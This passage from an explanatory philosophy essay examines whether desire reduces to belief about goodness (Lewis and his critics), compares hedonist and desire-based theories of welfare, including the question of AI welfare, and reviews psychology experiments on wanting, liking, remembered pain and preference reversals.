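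A familiar objection is that people could no longer disagree about what is good. On this view, if I call something good and you deny it, I am reporting my approval and you are reporting your lack of it, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that if we assume our minds work alike, a difference in attitude suggests that one of us has made a mistake. This gives us something to argue about, though it is still odd if neither of us has said anything the other must deny.

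Hájek and Pettit's proposal avoids the theorem, but it ties desire to a person's beliefs about her own approval. That is a large concession for anyone who wanted desire to follow from beliefs about how things are independently of anyone's desires. Hájek and Pettit more or less accept this. They suggest that Hume meant to separate desires from beliefs about the desire-independent world, and that Lewis's results support him on that point.

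Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues instead that Lewis begs the question. Campbell derives from the thesis that P(A is good) must equal P(something good happens | A). Conditionalising on A a second time makes no difference, so this quantity can't differ from P(A is good | A). If so, Lewis was not entitled to spread credence over the table's four cells as if "A is good" were an ordinary proposition. But if it is an ordinary proposition, nothing stops us from drawing the table. If it isn't, Campbell needs another account of what a person believes when she believes that A is good, and Lewis's work on conditionals makes one hard to give. Campbell replies that those earlier results are controversial, and that they would be a different argument anyway.

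### Does learning that A is true leave its desirability alone?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. They point out that Lewis took his decision theory from Richard Jeffrey, who interpreted V(A) as how welcome the *news* that A is true would be. A tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" is not news, so Jeffrey gave it a fixed value of zero. The values of A and not-A, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore average to zero.

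Suppose a patient thinks she has an even chance of surviving an operation, and that news of the outcome would be worth +10 if she will survive and −10 if she won't. If her chance of surviving rises to 90% and the gap stays at 20, the values become +2 and −18. Once she is certain she will survive, the news that she will is worth nothing. So the desirability of surviving changes as she becomes surer of it, which Invariance forbids. Bradley and Stefánsson connect this with Socrates's claim in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they lack. The same idea caused trouble for Ehrenfels over the coat he already owned.

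Without Invariance, the voter's numbers are no longer contradictory. The desirability of hiring Neiss can be 2/3 after the colleague's remark and 1/2 after she learns that he has the job.

Lewis argued for Invariance by considering possibilities so specific that they include the truth about what is good. He asked how good it would be if pain were the only good thing and we were all about to suffer terribly forever. He said he had to answer that it would be good, because we follow the hypothesis about goodness built into the case rather than our own opinion. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this argument requires propositions that describe their own goodness, which opponents of Hume need not believe in.

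Bradley and List had also separated facts from values, by treating each possible world as a set of physical facts paired with a set of facts about what is good. If a person's credences about the two are independent, and she learns only physical facts, then the thesis and Invariance are both true for suitable propositions. If they aren't independent, Bradley and List see no reason to insist on Invariance. They conclude that three claims can't all be true: the thesis, Invariance, and the claim that A is sometimes evidence about its own goodness. Lewis gave up the thesis, but one could instead give up either of the others.

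However, giving up Invariance has an awkward result for the simple thesis. The patient who is certain that she will survive can still be certain that surviving is good. But if V measures news value, the V she assigns to surviving has fallen to neutral, and the thesis implies that her credence that surviving is good should have fallen too. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numerical scale has shifted, and that her ranking of possible worlds is unchanged. That is a fair defence of using such a scale, but it gives "believing that A is good" an unusual meaning.

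### The wrong thesis?

Weintraub (2007) charged that Lewis was attacking a view nobody needed to hold, and the patient's case helps show why someone might think so. Daskal (2010), in *Absolute value as belief*, agrees that no sensible opponent of Hume would endorse Lewis's formula, and offers a replacement that he argues is safe from arguments like Lewis's. The criticism of the formula seems right. In ordinary speech, believing strongly that something is good is different from being eager for it to happen, but Lewis's equation requires the two to rise and fall together exactly. Smith's claim that a rational person who judges an action desirable has *some* motivation to do it is much weaker, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

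Piller is also suspicious of the argument because it would prove too much if it showed that no belief can rationally require a desire. Someone who deliberates well and concludes that an option is best will want to take it, whatever "best" means. Even a follower of Hume, for whom the best option is the one that best serves her desires, should want to do what she believes is best in that sense. Piller's solution is to treat degrees of goodness as expectations, which change with the evidence. A lottery ticket becomes more valuable when it is declared the winner, and someone who was certain of its old value can become equally certain of its new one.

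Lewis's theorem shows that, given Invariance and conditionalisation, there is no fixed claim that A is good whose probability always equals the desirability of A. Beliefs about value may still guide desire, or even determine it completely. Lewis discussed a view on which the desirability of A is the probability, given A, that something objectively good happens. On this view, a rational person's beliefs fix all her desires. According to Campbell, Lewis called it comparatively unproblematic and did not try to refute it, although it is further from Hume than the thesis he attacked.

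The voter who backs Meane could therefore get his desire from his beliefs alone, by estimating how good the department would be with each candidate. Lewis could still say that a cold desire for a good department moves the voter. Both descriptions give the same V, so we can't use the mathematics to decide which is correct.

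## Is felt value different from getting what one prefers?

Suppose the philosophy department hires Meane. The voter who reluctantly backed Meane gets what he wanted, but Neiss is the colleague whose company he would have enjoyed. Philosophers use *welfare* or *well-being* to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. Two leading theories of welfare disagree about whether the vote has made the voter's own life go better.

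According to *hedonism*, only pleasant experiences are good in themselves for a person, and only unpleasant ones are bad. Daniel Kahneman's "experienced utility", which adds up how each moment of an experience feels, measures welfare in roughly this way. The simplest form of the *desire theory*, as the philosopher Chris Heathwood defines it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, holds that getting what she wants is good in itself for a person and not getting it is bad. Most desire theorists add that the stronger the desire, the more its satisfaction benefits her. Objective-list theories, a third group, hold that goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit people in their own right.

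To judge how the cellist's year went, a hedonist will look at her 8s and 5s, while a desire theorist will ask what she wanted, how strongly, and whether she got it.

### Same feelings, different lives

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. The cellist could float in a tank with electrodes on her brain and feel as if she were playing Bach to a full hall. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, takes the example to show that hedonism is false. Two beings can have the same experiences and differ in well-being, for instance because only one has satisfied desires.

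A hedonist can reply that refusing the machine doesn't show that life inside it would be worse *for the person*, who might refuse because she distrusts the technicians or because her children need her. This is a fair point about the choice, but it doesn't apply when we compare two cellists from outside, one on a stage and one in a tank, who feel exactly the same. Many people still think the one in the tank has the worse life.

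Derek Parfit described the opposite kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). I meet a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and I come to strongly want her to recover. We never meet again, and years later she recovers without my knowing. The simple desire theory implies that her recovery makes my life go better, which is hard to believe.

People can also be disappointed when they know they have got what they wanted. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2006) imagines longing for the taste of Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he loved as a child. He finds some and they taste exactly as he wanted, but the taste is horribly sweet. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called such a thing a "Dead Sea apple", which turns to dust and ashes when eaten. In the desire theory, "satisfied" only means that the wanted thing has come about, so a person can have a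 satisfied desire without *feeling* satisfied.

### Which desires count?

Desire theorists could exclude the case of the stranger by counting only a person's desires about her own life. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, objects that this would exclude too many desires. If a fan wants nothing more than for her team to win, the win seems good for her, even though her desire is about the team.

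A common alternative is to count *informed desires*, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and could vividly imagine each option. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, describes how Richard Brandt and Bernard Williams used a similar idea to explain which reasons for action people have. Counting informed desires solves the cereal case, since he wouldn't have wanted the cereal had he known how it would taste now. But it doesn't solve the stranger case, because learning more about her disease needn't make me care less about her recovery.

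Compulsions can also persist when people are fully informed. Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that makes her wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and she always has a supply, so she never suffers the agony of going without. She knows all this and satisfies the desire every morning, but it is absurd to conclude that giving her the drug made her better off.

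Heathwood considers informed-desire theories untenable. One worry is that the informed person may be too different from the actual one. A woman might want a season ticket to the opera if she knew everything about it, but as she is now, she might be bored through every act. Peter Railton wrote that what is good for a person must be something "he would find in some degree compelling or attractive". Railton allows some idealising, because he means what the person would find attractive if he were rational and aware. A theorist who accepts this condition still has to say how far the idealising can go before what attracts the idealised person is no longer good for the actual one.

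Heathwood prefers to count people's actual desires but to distinguish two senses of "desire". In the *behavioural* sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, and she wants most whatever she would choose first. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, she wants what appeals to her, and the more it appeals, the more she wants it. Justin Gosling gave an example in 1969. A man longs to go for a walk after a morning's work, but a note arrives from a depressed friend, and with a sinking heart he visits the friend instead. He wanted the visit more in the behavioural sense, because he chose it, but he didn't want it at all in the genuine-attraction sense. Lewis's warm and cold desires are a version of the same distinction.

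Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters for welfare. He tests the proposal on cases that trouble the simple theory:

- You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You say you are full and let her have it, and you never regret this. You did what you most wanted in the behavioural sense, but it was surely a sacrifice.
- A smoker spends a month fighting constant cravings because he is afraid of cancer. At every moment he gets what he most wants, which is not to smoke, yet he would call it an awful month.
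- Lois, visiting a museum, overhears people saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She now wants not to be eaten by one. She would give up almost anything else that day to have this desire satisfied, and it is satisfied, but she is no better off than if she had heard nothing.

In each case, the person satisfies a behavioural desire for something that attracts them little or not at all. So do Parfit's addict and Quinn's radio man, at least if the drug and the radios hold no appeal for them. Under this proposal, generosity can still benefit the giver. If you are delighted to see your friend enjoy the pizza, giving it away may be best for you too.

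Economists' theories of welfare mostly use the behavioural sense, partly because choices reveal it. Heathwood replies that making welfare easier to measure does not make a theory true. If he is right, the cellist's 80 evenings of watching videos show what she wanted only in the behavioural sense, which matters less for how well her life went. They don't show whether the videos appealed to her or her phone was just within reach.

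Requiring genuine attraction still doesn't exclude Parfit's stranger, since my hope that she would recover was warm enough to count. To exclude her, a desire theorist could also require that the person *believe* she has got what she wants. Heathwood took this route in an earlier paper, *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*. He calls the combination of desire and belief "subjective satisfaction", identifies it with pleasure, and concludes that the most plausible form of hedonism and the most plausible form of the desire theory are the same theory. But the cellist in the tank believes that she is playing to a full hall, so her desire to do so is subjectively satisfied, and the theory can no longer explain what is wrong with the machine. A desire theorist therefore seems to have to either count desires whose satisfaction a person never learns of or accept that the tank is as good as the stage.

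### Is pleasure a kind of desire satisfaction?

If pleasure is a matter of getting what one wants, hedonists and desire theorists have less to disagree about. Heathwood's argument for this view of pleasure starts from how varied pleasures are. Lying in a hot bath, receiving an ovation and finishing a crossword are all pleasant, but they don't seem to share a single sensation. Some philosophers answer that pleasantness is a feature of experiences in the way that loudness is a feature of otherwise different sounds. Heathwood answers that pleasant experiences are all ones the person wants to be having. This also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, which would be puzzling if they were just two sensations, like a note on a piano and a note on a banjo.

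For bodily sensations, he builds up a definition in steps. The first attempt is that a sensation is pleasant if the person who has it wants it to occur. But someone cleaning a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting, because it tells her that the alcohol is working, and the sting still hurts. So she must want the sensation for its own sake. The cereal then causes trouble, since Heathwood did want that taste for its own sake, right up to the first mouthful. So the desire must exist at the same time as the sensation. Even this isn't enough. A man could wish that he were smelling roses while he was in fact smelling them without realising it, and he would get no pleasure from that. His desire has to be about the very sensation he is having. This gives the final version:

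A sensation is pleasant at a given time if and only if, at that time, the person having it wants it to be occurring for its own sake, and her desire is about that sensation itself.

The definition allows for pleasant surprises. If a woman unexpectedly smells fresh bread, the smell is pleasant as long as she gives it what Heathwood calls a mental "thumbs up" when she smells it, even if she didn't want it beforehand.

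Heathwood also points out that some people can't bear the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard while others don't mind it. If the unpleasantness were in the sound as heard, one group would have to be wrong about their own experience. A perfume can likewise become sickening over an afternoon even if its smell stays the same. But it is hard to know whether a smell does stay the same for someone who has come to hate it, and Heathwood's opponents can say that its pleasantness is what has changed.

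Aquinas would have rejected the definition, because he held that nobody can want what he already has. The same idea caused Ehrenfels's difficulty with his coat. Heathwood answers with the example of a man who leaves his dirty car out in the rain to get a free wash. Asked whether he would like it in the garage, the man says he wants it right where it is. This seems an ordinary use of "want". Heathwood adds that if someone insists on keeping the word for things we lack, Heathwood can use another word for our favourable attitude to things we have.

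On this account, the cellist's 8 reflects how much she wanted the experience of playing while she was having it. Every sensory pleasure would then be a satisfied desire, though many satisfied desires would bring no pleasure. Even if her choice and her rating both come down to desire, the choice could be a poor guide to the rating, so the ratings aren't redundant. She chose the videos because of what she wanted at seven o'clock, while the 5 reflects what she wanted from moment to moment for the rest of the evening.

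### Wanting it because it is pleasant

Most people would say that we want an experience because of how it feels. Someone who is asked why she wants to stay in a hot bath will say that it feels lovely, and if asked why she wants a headache to stop, she will say that it hurts. If feeling lovely just consists in her wanting the experience, then "because it feels lovely" doesn't explain why she wants it, though it certainly sounds like an explanation.

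This objection is awkward for Heathwood because of his reply to a different one. The philosopher Wayne Sumner suggested that someone might want to feel pins and needles because the sensation is interesting, without finding it pleasant. Heathwood replies that "because it's interesting" is a reason, and that a person who has a reason for wanting something doesn't want it purely for its own sake. In his example, he wants to go into a pub so that he can order a beer, and to order it so that he can taste it, but he can find no reason for wanting to taste it.

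Many drinkers would answer that beer tastes good. If that is a reason of the same kind as "because it's interesting", then by Heathwood's own test their desire for the taste isn't purely for its own sake, and his definition implies that the taste isn't pleasant. He has to say that "it tastes good" only repeats that they like it and want it. That position is consistent and may be right about beer, but it is much less convincing about pain. When someone burns her hand, the hurting seems to come first and to make her want it to stop.

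The alternative view is that pleasant experiences share the quality of *feeling good*, and that people want them for that reason. Heathwood mentions this view and grants that it escapes one of his arguments, that a creature indifferent to a mere sensation would have no reason to seek it. A feeling that feels good seems worth having, whoever has it. But someone who holds this view still has to explain what the bath and the crossword have in common, and saying that they both feel good explains little.

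### Does a pleasant feeling describe or command?

A dispute about valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experiences, bears on the same question. Both sides agree that pleasant states represent something. *Evaluativists* hold that a pleasant state represents its object as good, much as a statement would. *Imperativists* hold that it has the content of a command, "more of this!", and that an unpleasant state has the content "less of this!".

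Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, defends evaluativism, the view that valence represents things as good or bad. By "good" he means adaptive value, roughly what helps an organism survive and reproduce. An organism can represent this value without having a concept of goodness. He compares the representation to the rough sense of number that lets an animal tell a bigger group from a smaller one without counting.

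When an apple tastes better than someone expected, her brain registers the difference and raises the value it has stored for apples, so next time she expects more. Carruthers thinks we can explain this learning entirely in terms of values, without mentioning commands. He also argues that a command to do something should involve brain areas that plan actions or maintain goals, whereas valence mainly involves others, including the orbitofrontal cortex behind the eyes. His third argument is that people stare at gruesome accidents. If their horror were a command to have less of this experience, they should look away.

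Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward defend a form of imperativism in which a pleasant experience commands more of itself ("more of me!"). Manolo Martínez prefers commands about the world, such as "get more of this apple!". *The informational profile of valence* (Martínez and Barlassina 2026) argues that either version is better than evaluativism. It proposes that a mental state is more like a command if it carries more information about what the creature will do than about the world, and if it occurs nearer to action than to sensation in the brain's processing. For example, seeing a tree carries a lot of information about the tree and little about what the person will do next, while an instruction to move the right hand carries information mostly about what the person will do.

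They apply the tests to a 1976 experiment by G. D. Mower, in which people rated how pleasant different temperatures felt. Warmth was pleasant to people whose bodies were too cold and unpleasant to those whose bodies were too hot. So we can infer almost nothing from a high rating alone about the temperature of the stimulus or of the body. But the rating is a good guide to behaviour, since people seek more of what feels pleasant and less of what doesn't.

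An evaluativist can say that the rating carries information about the combination of body and stimulus, that is, whether this temperature is good for this body now. Martínez and Barlassina reply that the combination is a disjointed property, "cold body and warm stimulus, or hot body and cool stimulus", and that minds don't usually represent such properties. This reply seems weak, because in both cases the stimulus brings the body back towards its normal temperature, which is as unified a property as any an organism might need to track.

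Their reply to the argument from the brain is stronger. "Get more of this!" is neither an instruction to the muscles nor an intention. A marathon runner who hits the wall feels a strong "less of this!" in her legs and still intends to finish. They also point out that neuroscientists who say a brain area codes for "value" are using a notion from decision theory that measures preferences. This leaves open whether preferences are beliefs about goodness, which is what Broome and Lewis disagreed about.

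If imperativism is right, feeling is closer to desire than it seems, because a command has the same direction of fit as a desire. Martínez and Barlassina count valence as one conative state among many and hold that it moves us directly. Carruthers thinks it moves us indirectly, for example by feeding into a decision that produces an intention. On his view, a creature could in principle represent the coffee as good and do nothing about it until it decides something.

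Even so, imperativism wouldn't show that pleasure is getting what one prefers. A person may receive the command to have more coffee when the pot is empty, and the command then goes unfulfilled. On Heathwood's view, by contrast, the desire involved in pleasure is already satisfied, because the sensation the person wants is occurring. Imperativists also need to answer an example that Heathwood takes from David Perry, in which someone walking past a garden enjoys the scent without the least inclination to linger or sniff again. They can reply that the command was faint or that the person had somewhere to be, but Perry's point was that enjoyment needn't involve any such inclination.

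### Goals without feelings

If felt value and satisfied preference are distinct, some beings might have only one of them. Chalmers describes *philosophical Vulcans*, conscious beings who can perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They don't eat for enjoyment, but they may work for years to advance science because they judge it important.

Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that we should not kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. He also argues that if someone's pleasures and pains were all tiny, her life would surely still matter about as much as anyone's, and it would be odd if the small step from tiny feelings to none made an enormous moral difference.

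These judgements are about moral status, or whether a being matters for its own sake, and they don't settle whether anything is good or bad *for* a Vulcan. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) separates the two questions. It tentatively suggests that a Vulcan's life contains no basic goods or bads, but adds that this lack might itself be bad for the Vulcan compared with the life she could have. In that case, we would have strong moral reasons to give her the capacity to feel if we could.

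Chalmers thinks that Vulcans have non-affective desires, and that these matter about as much as affective ones. Heathwood's distinction makes this hard to accept as a claim about welfare. A Vulcan who pursues science without finding it appealing has only behavioural desires, which Heathwood excludes. Chalmers can answer that she differs from the radio man because she has a considered view that science is worth advancing. But Gosling's dutiful friend also had a considered view, and the visit still seemed to make him worse off.

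Chalmers is inclined to think that unconscious "zombies", who could behave just as we do, have no moral status even if they have non-affective desires. He tentatively suggests that this is because things can be meaningful, and so valuable, only to a conscious being. Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that any explanation of why zombies lack moral status also applies to Vulcans. As Chalmers reports, Smithies supports his view with the example of a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. The blob is conscious, but nothing seems to make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is unsure about the blob, but thinks the case is different for a creature that can think.

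The dispute matters in practice because engineers know more about building perception and reasoning into AI systems than about building in feeling. Chalmers thinks it seriously possible that conscious AI systems will exist before any that can feel pleasure or pain. If only beings with such feelings matter morally, people could treat these systems as tools. But doing so might be a moral catastrophe if Chalmers is right that conscious beings matter even without those feelings.

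In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether AI systems could have welfare without being conscious. They focus on *language agents*, which combine a language model with other components so that it can pursue goals over time. They argue that such agents have beliefs and desires, according to leading theories of both. If welfare consists in satisfied desires, or in goods such as knowledge, existing technology may be enough to create systems with welfare. They think this makes AI welfare more probable, but don't regard it as established.

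The replies dispute different steps of the argument. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* argues that the leading versions of hedonism, the desire theory and the objective-list theory don't imply this about current systems. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit contends that the argument doesn't show that consciousness is unnecessary for welfare, and that dropping the requirement leads to stranger results than keeping it. Veit concludes that consciousness, or more precisely sentience, should remain a requirement.

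*AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* connects the question to a restriction that many desire theorists place on human welfare. They count only genuine desires, so that satisfying a compulsion doesn't make a person better off. An AI system that reliably pursues its goals has something like desire in the behavioural sense. But if genuine desire requires a connection to felt experience, a system without experience has no genuine desires, and achieving its goals does it no good. A theorist who holds that such a system has welfare therefore needs another explanation of why Parfit's addict gains nothing from her morning injection.

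## Do wanting, liking, judging and choosing come apart in experiments?

Parfit's addict takes a drug she doesn't enjoy, and Heathwood's cereal lover gets exactly the taste he longed for and hates it. Both examples are invented, but psychologists and neuroscientists have found several similar gaps in real animals and people. They rarely measure exactly what philosophers mean by wanting, liking or valuing, so the results need some interpretation.

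### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. If dopamine produced pleasure, rats without it should stop licking their lips.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas. They never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they licked their lips normally when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that makes food more palatable increased their lip-licking, which suggests that the lip-licking is not a fixed reflex.

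Raising dopamine increases motivation. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with more dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, but they don't reliably show more signs of enjoying it.

Berridge and Robinson call the kind of motivation that depends on dopamine *incentive salience*, the pull that a reward or a cue associated with it exerts at a particular moment. They also call it "wanting", with quotation marks to distinguish it from wanting in the ordinary sense. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes ordinary wanting as a cognitive desire *that* something be the case. Incentive salience depends more on cues than on goals, and *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* notes that it can be unconscious.

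Studies of people also suggest that dopamine affects wanting more than liking. People report wanting food, cocaine or heroin less when researchers suppress their dopamine with drugs or diet, but they don't report liking them less. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

Robinson and Berridge discuss a study by Fischman in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave them salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they described as a placebo, though they wouldn't work for an actual placebo.

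Robinson and Berridge use incentive salience to explain addiction. They argue that in susceptible people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-reactive to drug cues, and that this can last for years. "Wanting" then grows even if liking stays the same or declines, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended. They note that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. Some researchers doubt that the theory covers heroin and other opioids, because they think opioid use may not require this dopamine system. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it does, but accept that this is controversial.

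It is also unclear how often wanting and liking separate in healthy people. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the separation as a departure from the norm that often involves drugs or illness. Robinson and Berridge cite one experiment that found it in ordinary adults, but the result falls far short of explaining 80 evenings of videos. Happy or angry faces, flashed too briefly to see, changed how much people wanted a drink, without any change they could detect in how they felt.

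If researchers can change one response and leave another alone, the two have at least partly separate causes, but this doesn't show which of them is desire in the philosopher's sense. The rats don't clearly refute Heathwood's view that pleasure consists in wanting a sensation while it occurs, even though they seem to enjoy sugar and want nothing. He could reply that a rat may want a taste while it lasts and still be unable to go and get more, and lip-licking doesn't rule this out. The experiments also didn't test valuing directly, because nobody asked the cocaine users what they thought was worthwhile. The results do support one part of Watson's account, that people have a source of motivation that doesn't depend on their judgement.

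### The cold-water experiment

In 1997 Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin contrasted *experienced utility*, or summed feeling, with *decision utility*, the weight an option has in a person's choices. Kahneman already had evidence that people don't always choose what would feel best, so the two can rank options differently.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students complete two cold-water trials. In the short trial, they kept one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they kept the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then left it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. They used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds, the average rating was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, where it then fell by 2.65 over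 the extra 30 seconds. The students then chose which trial to repeat. Since the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, anyone trying to minimise pain should have picked the short trial, but 22 of the 32 (69%) picked the long one. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 participants picked the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that when people evaluate a past episode, they seem to roughly average its worst and last moments and largely ignore how long it lasted. In an earlier study, people saw series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it contains more total discomfort (19 against 15). This fits the explanation, because the average of the worst and last ratings is (8 + 4)/2 = 6 for the longer series and (8 + 8)/2 = 8 for the shorter one.

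The same rule explains which students chose the long trial, though the groups are small. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end of the long trial, 17 chose it. The other 11 felt little or no improvement; 6 of them chose the short trial and 5 chose the long one.

Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the students valued a gentler ending and thought it worth the extra pain. They report that nothing in the students' comments suggested this, and they don't believe a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have turned it down. Most of the students also said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused *less* discomfort overall. On average they knew it had lasted longer, but this hardly affected their choices.

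The students' choices therefore matched their judgements, which were wrong about the experience. Someone who cares only about avoiding pain could choose the long trial if she misremembers which trial hurt more. So the experiment shows that people's choices don't always reveal which experience felt better, but not that people want something other than feeling good.

If a doctor added a period of milder pain to the end of a painful procedure, patients might remember it as less bad and be readier to repeat it. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but those who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should count. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the results pose no serious ethical dilemma for doctors.

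### Choosing the less happy option

To find out whether people knowingly choose something other than their own happiness, researchers have to ask them, before they choose, which option they expect to make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 Americans pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier, or more satisfied with life. The sample consisted of 1,066 people in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six.

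The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, and when they differed, they tended to differ in the same direction. In Denver, 12% of people said they would be happier in the job with more sleep but would choose the one with more money, while only 1% said the reverse. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as friends or a visit home, people favoured the money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness.

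Expected happiness also predicted the students' choice of fruit better than it predicted some of the decisions that matter most to them. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% of the students who expected one to make them happier chose the other. When it was between following their interests and a more practical career, 35% expected to be happier following their interests but chose the career, and 3% did the opposite.

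Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect 11 other aspects of their lives. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, the other 11 aspects explained 21%, and all 12 together explained 41%. Happiness was by far the best single predictor. A one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 0.46 points in how firmly a student chose an option. The rise was 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. These weights are rough, partly because aspects near the top of the list got larger ones.

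Some of the respondents were also asked which option they would want themselves to choose, a question close to Frankfurt's idea of second-order desire. In 28% of cases, this differed from the option they said they would choose. This is about as close as any of these experiments comes to separating what people choose from what they endorse. Weak self-control might explain those cases, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between happiness and choice, because purpose and the other aspects still mattered when Benjamin and colleagues left those cases out or used the endorsed option instead of the chosen one. Only 7% of the students called any mismatch between their choices and their expected happiness a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret one.

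All the choices were hypothetical, and people can be wrong about what will make them happy. Asking the same person both questions may also have exaggerated the gap by suggesting the answers should differ. When different people answered each question, the average difference between choice and expected happiness fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. Still, the result is stronger evidence than the cold-water study that people want things besides feeling good, because their choices went against their own predictions.

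The apparent size of the gap depends on what counts as happiness. In Denver, choices conflicted with expected life satisfaction 11% of the time and with each of two measures of happiness 17% of the time. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 561 American medical students about their choice of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Their choices again matched their expected life satisfaction more closely than how happy they expected to feel. But *Would you choose to be happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos) asked a large sample of people in Britain and the United States to trade off different goods, and they preferred feeling good to being satisfied with their lives. They preferred both to income, family and career success, but not to health. Life satisfaction may predict choices well because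 people judge it by everything they care about, including things that have little to do with how they feel.

### Two rankings of the same bets

The studies so far assume that people have a ranking for researchers to discover. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments that cast doubt on this. They used pairs of bets like these:

- The safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
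- The long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets pay almost the same on average. The safe bet is worth 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot is worth 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between the bets in each pair and, separately, to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they chose the safe bet.

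Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet but would sell it for $3.80, while she wants $6 for the long shot. If these prices really are the sums she finds exactly as good as the bets, then:

u(long shot) = u($6) > u($3.80) = u(safe bet) > u(long shot).

The long shot would have to be better than itself, so no utility function fits all her answers.

Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments with real payments that were designed to discredit the finding, but it persisted.

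The usual explanation is that people focus on different features of the bets when they price them than when they choose between them. Prices are in dollars, so people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. When they choose, the chance of winning matters more. Slovic and others concluded more generally that people often construct a preference when asked for it instead of looking up one they already have. If so, we can't treat either the choice or the price as the true preference and the other as an error.

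People may construct their preferences when choosing between unfamiliar things of similar value, but they don't construct every preference from nothing. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, gave 718 people pairs of bets in which one was plainly better, and they chose the better one about 95% of the time. Hardly anyone cares about the kind of bets Lichtenstein and Slovic used, either. A person might have no settled ranking of two gambles and still value her children's health over her own comfort, however the question was put. The reversals suggest that a single answer may not reflect what someone values, and the same caution applies to both the cellist's remark about the cello and her evenings.

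### Valuation without a choice

Brentano and Scheler thought people can rank things without choosing between them. Brain scans seem to be a way to test this, because they can record brain activity while a person isn't choosing, or even thinking about what she likes.

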